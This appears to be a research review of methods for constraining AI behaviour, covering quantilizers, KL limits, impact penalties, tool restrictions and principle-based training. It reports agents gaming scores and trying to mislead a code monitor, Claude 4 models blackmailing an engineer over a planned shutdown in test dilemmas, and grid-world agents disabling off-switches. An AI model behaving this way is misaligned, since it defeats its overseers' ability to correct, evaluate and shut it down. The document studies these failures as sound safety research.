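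Direct evidence of over-optimisation against rubrics is mixed. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment with 402 prompts, each with an average of 7.4 criteria written by experts. The researchers trained a small model on 80% of the prompts, using a Gemini model as the judge, and kept the rest for validation. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. To test whether the gain depended on that judge, the researchers had a GPT model grade fresh answers from before and after training. Its grades also improved, but the result was inconclusive, and an experiment this small could easily miss a real gain.

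Several judges may be harder to fool than one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a panel of models to produce the training reward, whereas earlier work usually used a single fixed judge and treated the choice as a minor detail. The paper also mentions a parallel effort that trains with rubrics and holds out a panel to detect reward hacking. A panel helps against mistakes that only one member makes, but if all the members approve of the same polite sales tactic, the agent gets a more consistent reward to exploit.

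### AI agents that reduce measurable failures

Once a failure has a score, AI agents can also search for training methods to mitigate it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, prompt injection and privacy violations. Each failure had several public benchmarks, some of which use fixed rules to score answers while others use a language model.

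Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel, using small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any scores. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program evaluated it. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

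The design made the score difficult to exploit. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% would score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any benchmark. A method that scored 0.6 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third would get 0, although its ordinary average is 0.4. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them entirely. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

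For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the failure in almost all multi-turn audits, in which another AI tries to provoke it. Using several benchmarks seems to have been important, because the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised for only one.

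The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not change their results.

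Even random errors become exploitable when an agent can pick the best of many scores. If a score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of 150 scores for the same model will be about 5 points too high on average. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed their code. None of the team's reported methods came from a run with cheating. The team warns that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

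In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 training examples and reached 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, but the audit measured only those ten failures. The agents work by improving a benchmark score, so they cannot work on a failure that has no benchmark.

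### Judging research that has no score

AI is also strong at designing experiments when the result is a number. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model chose the experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert attempt on each task.

There is no such number for deciding which safety research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well models choose between two research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard. A language model wrote the proposals. For each question, four researchers rated the proposals separately on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

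Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions and the removal of all ratings that the raters did not feel strongly about. Some of the original disagreement came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix, and some was about whether a technique would work, which an experiment might eventually settle. The team then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

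The best model tested in *TASTE*, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance, including some that do very well on other benchmarks. With only 92 pairs, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the model, because the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model did very little reasoning and could not search the web.

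If a judge picks the better proposal 60% of the time, whatever the proposals are like, TPR − FPR is 0.2 and training against it would slowly produce better proposals. But the errors do not look random. Fable 5 matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, while guessing would get about nine. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was written for. An agent trained against such a judge would probably learn to write proposals that fit the question, whether or not the research was worth doing.

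*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on tasks that are hard to supervise can contain systematic errors that both the AI agents and the people checking them miss, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned the next model. For the ten measured failures, a hidden benchmark could expose a method that only looked good. The nearest equivalent for a choice between research proposals is a second group of researchers, who would agree with the first group about three-quarters of the time on the clearest cases.

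## Methods that limit behaviour without detecting violations

Some methods limit what a system does without checking, while it runs, whether it has broken a constraint. They keep the system close to trusted behaviour, penalise large effects, withhold dangerous tools or teach it principles. Since these methods don't use a judge to detect violations, the system cannot learn to exploit one during training. People still have to make judgments about the constraint, but at other points, such as when they decide whose behaviour to trust.

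### Quantilizers

An ordinary optimiser picks the action it expects to be most useful, even if that action only seems useful because the score used to judge it leaves something out. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer alternative in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a trusted person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an optimiser.

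Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them sum to one, and never takes any other action. (If an action straddles the boundary, only part of its probability counts.) For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q,

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

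Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost. So a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth has at most 10 times the base's expected cost. Nobody has to compute or even specify c, because the inequality holds for every non-negative cost. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this guarantee has higher expected usefulness.

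The retailer could use the messages of its most trusted staff as the base. In this example, repeated reminders about the discount sell the most, and simply answering the customer's question sells the least:

| Reply to a hesitant customer | Trusted staff | 10% quantilizer | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add repeated reminders | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| Add one reminder | 18% | 80% | 0% |
| Answer the question only | 80% | 0% | 0% |

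If raters consider half of the repeated reminders to be pressure, the violation rate is 1% for the staff, 10% for the quantilizer and 50% for the optimiser. A stricter group might object to all the repeated reminders and 40% of the single ones, which would make the rate 9.2% for the staff and 52% for the quantilizer. The quantilizer's rate is at most ten times the staff's by either standard, and the retailer did not have to choose between them. But by the stricter standard, ten times the staff's rate is 92%, so the limit guarantees little.

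### Rare disasters and repeated decisions

Suppose the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and q is 1/1,000. The quantilizer's chance is at most 1,000 times as high, or one in 1,000. The chance reaches that limit if every disastrous action ranks in the top thousandth, which is likely when the disaster is a side effect of actions that score very well.

The risk also adds up over repeated decisions. Over 1,000 independent decisions, a person who behaved like the base distribution would have about a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, while a quantilizer whose risk reached its bound would have a 63% chance. A larger q would be safer but less useful. If a brilliant plan turns up only once in a billion draws from the base distribution, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to choose it reliably, and the bound on the chance of disaster then exceeds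 100%.

Harm that depends on a combination of decisions can grow even faster. If a quantilizer with q = 1/10 makes six separate decisions, it can be up to a million times as likely as the base to produce a particular sequence. Six individually ordinary trades might together manipulate a market. Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but then the system has to rank whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that costs are independent, so it doesn't cover this kind of harm.

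MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. The base may then look acceptable only because its large benefits offset its large harms, and a quantilizer could multiply the harms while losing the benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proved that the guarantee no longer holds if the usefulness score can leave out unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms.

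Carey tested approximate quantilizers in three simulations where the score differed from the real aim. A one-legged robot, for example, was supposed to hop forward but earned its score by leaning forward, so an optimiser learned to fall over. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They did better on the real aim than the optimisers in all three simulations. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two simulations. Scaling this up remains difficult, and in a comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one of the people behind a related proposal described training a quantilizer as an open problem.

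### Whose behaviour the base really describes

The bound depends on how often the base distribution causes harm, so somebody has to measure that rate. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million, people would need to check about three million samples and find no harm in any of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer samples. It samples from a second model that produces harmful replies more often, then corrects for the difference. In the same paper, repeated sampling also produced unsafe replies from models that had passed as safe. But the method needs a judge of harmfulness, so a violation test is still required before the quantilizer runs. As in certification, even a few false positives from the judge would outnumber such rare failures.

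In practice, the base is usually a model that imitates people, since nobody can write down the probability of everything a person might do. Suppose the retailer's staff never threaten customers, but the model gives threats a probability of one in 10,000 because it can't rule them out. If threats sell well, a quantilizer with q = 1/1000 may threaten customers one time in ten. Its bound still holds relative to the model, but not relative to the staff's actual behaviour.

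Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found this problem in a related safeguard that developers commonly use to train chatbots. It limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy departs from its base. A quantilizer also obeys such a limit, because its KL divergence from the base never exceeds ln(1/q). Cohen and colleagues proved that when the base is an ideal learner that imitates trusted people, a policy can stay close to it and still earn almost the maximum reward. The policy waits for a simple event that has never happened before, then switches to simple behaviour that those people would never choose. The base must assign some probability to this behaviour because it has no evidence about what people would do after such an event.

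The experiment used a much weaker learner. One language model played a teacher, another copy of the base model played a student, and the teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a divergence budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model rated silence as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence.

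With a budget of 10, the teacher still became somewhat more silent. That budget corresponds to q = 1/22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. The trained teacher therefore probably differed more from real people than from the model that imitated them. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's transcripts above the budget-20 teacher's in 89% of comparisons.

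Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitation of the trusted person. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns, and it asks a person for help when the models disagree. It chooses the plausible models by the same rule as the guardrail of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues. If the true model is among them, the imitation never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so limiting how far a system departs from the imitation also limits how far it departs from the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitation at scale, and people would have to remain available to answer its requests for help. Conformal policy control also limits how much more likely an action can become, but it relies on labelled violations to set that limit.

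### Penalising impact instead of harm

A robot told to fetch a box may break a vase on the way if its reward doesn't mention vases. Designers could list everything it must not break, but they would forget something. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises any large change in what the agent could achieve afterwards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals besides its real one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could expect under extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

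penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the ordinary reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are two extra goals, worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it will stay forever, reduces the first to 4. The penalty is 6/16, which reduces the reward by 0.25 when multiplied by λ = 0.67. A step around the crate might change the first goal's value by only 0.2 and reduce the reward by less than 0.01.

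In one small grid world, the shortest route to the goal pushed a crate into a corner. An ordinary agent took that route, but an agent with the penalty reached the goal without trapping the crate, although no one had specified that crates mattered. Its extra goals assigned random numbers to states. Five such goals were enough to prevent the damage, which suggests that an irreversible change interferes with many goals at once.

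The method failed in a grid world where the agent would be shut down unless it disabled an off-switch within two steps. The best outcome was to leave the switch alone, but the version that learned purely by trial and error disabled it. Being shut down forever would reduce the value of staying on by 250, so disabling the switch should have carried a large penalty. But the formula compares outcomes only one step ahead. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now changes the value by only 1. A version that used a perfect model to compare outcomes nine steps ahead left the switch alone and had the best result in all five grid worlds.

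When Turner and colleagues penalised only losses of ability, even the planning agent disabled its off-switch, because staying on counted as a gain and so wasn't penalised. When they compared each outcome with a world where the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed.

Q-values are a computable stand-in for side effects, so the designers don't have to define harm, though they must still choose the extra goals, the comparison and λ. The stand-in misses harm that leaves the agent's options unchanged. For example, a message that pressures a customer into buying a kettle hardly affects what the retailer's agent could do next. The method can also penalise good outcomes. Curing a disease would attract a large penalty because it would change a great deal. Turner and colleagues still had to define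 each side effect to score their experiments, though they hid the definitions from the agent.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty for language-model agents, where nobody can compute Q-values. They replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers, usually weaker models, and measure how far each action's scores differ from those of a safe default. They also adjust λ after every action:

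λ_new = λ_old + η × (loss − α),

where α is the target violation rate, η is the step size and the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise. They proved that the long-run rate settles at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided the default is always safe and a strong enough penalty always leads to it.

In one test, a coding agent offered three solutions to each of 300 software problems. About half the time, the researchers had told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Without the penalty, the system chose a flawed solution in 55% of cases. With a 5% target, it did so in exactly 5%. The researchers could score the violations themselves because they knew where they had asked for flaws. In a second test, on text adventure games with moral choices, a Claude model scored the violations, so this test relied on a learned judge. By that model's count, violations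 fell from 21.5% to 10.9% with a 10% target. Overman and Bayati add that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since it learns from violations that have already happened.

### Taking away the means

Developers can also make a vague constraint exact by restricting what the system can do. For example, "never make a payment" has far fewer borderline cases than "never make an unwise payment", almost none in fact, and it rules out every unwise payment along with the sensible ones. Developers can enforce it by not giving the agent a payment tool, so no program has to check for violations while the agent runs. Withholding network access similarly protects against leaks of private data. These restrictions are extreme cases of the conservative specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

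A restriction can also be partial. The retailer might let its agent refund up to £50 at a time and £1,000 a day. The agent then can't refund more than £1,000 in a day, however badly training went and whatever a customer talks it into. This limit needs no trusted base and no estimate of how often the agent misbehaves. If nine requests in ten are for £50 or less, staff handle only the remaining tenth, plus any that arrive after the agent reaches the daily limit.

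The coding experiment shows roughly how much restrictions can reduce an agent's performance. The agent solved 29% of the problems with 9 to 12 rounds of tool use, and 12% with 1 to 4 rounds. Overman and Bayati limited the rounds to create a cautious default. Losing network access might reduce performance by more or less than this, depending on the task.

A restriction blocks only the routes to harm that someone anticipated. An agent without network access may write a program that an engineer later runs on a connected computer, and an agent without payment rights may persuade an employee to pay. Developers therefore still have to judge which abilities could lead to harm, including through other people, though they can do so once, before deployment.

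Pressure on customers is hard to prevent by limiting behaviour because the agent applies it through language. The retailer could limit its agent to 40 messages that people have assessed and approved, but the agent can still pressure customers by sending several of them at the wrong moments. It also can't answer unexpected questions with only those messages.

### Teaching principles

A developer that can't take away a chatbot's use of language can try to shape how the chatbot uses it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, it has the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

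The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but this helped surprisingly little. The examples worked much better when the AI also explained its ethical reasoning. In the most efficient data, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gave thoughtful advice.

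| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Average misbehaviour in three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice relied on Claude's constitution, a 20,000-word account of the model's values, character and ethical framework (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). This is a different document from the list of restricted content used for Constitutional Classifiers. Another instance of Claude rewrote the first draft of each piece of advice after rereading it alongside the relevant part of the constitution. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

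In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues took models not yet trained to chat and trained them on invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, and were not about blackmail. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which reduced misbehaviour further.

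Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits that cover many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the test dilemmas improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result of those compared. The released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

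Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests and audits cover a finite set of situations and so cannot rule out harmful behaviour in others. Most of their experiments used Sonnet and Haiku models. Anthropic applied the methods to every Claude model it released from Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but the researchers have no systematic evidence about how well the methods will work as models become more capable. They describe aligning superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem.

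OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs with one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. The two scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests. The documents about badly behaved AIs did worsen behaviour in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. OpenAI calls these early results and has not ruled out other versions of the method. OpenAI and Anthropic used different documents and different models, so it is hard to tell which difference explains their different results.

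This kind of training can run without any test for violations. The retailer could train its agent on advice to salespeople who wonder how hard to push a hesitant customer, without anyone having to decide whether a second reminder counts as pressure. The method still relies on judgments by whoever writes the principles and by the models that rewrite and filter the examples. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they filtered examples with the model that predicts human preferences than when they asked a language model whether the AI had given in to temptation.

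To learn whether the training worked, the retailer would still need people or a learned judge to label the agent's conversations, and strict raters might see much less improvement than lenient ones. The retailer would also have to keep the test conversations out of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on examples close to a test can hide misbehaviour without removing much of it, so developers get a good score and lose one way of finding the problem.
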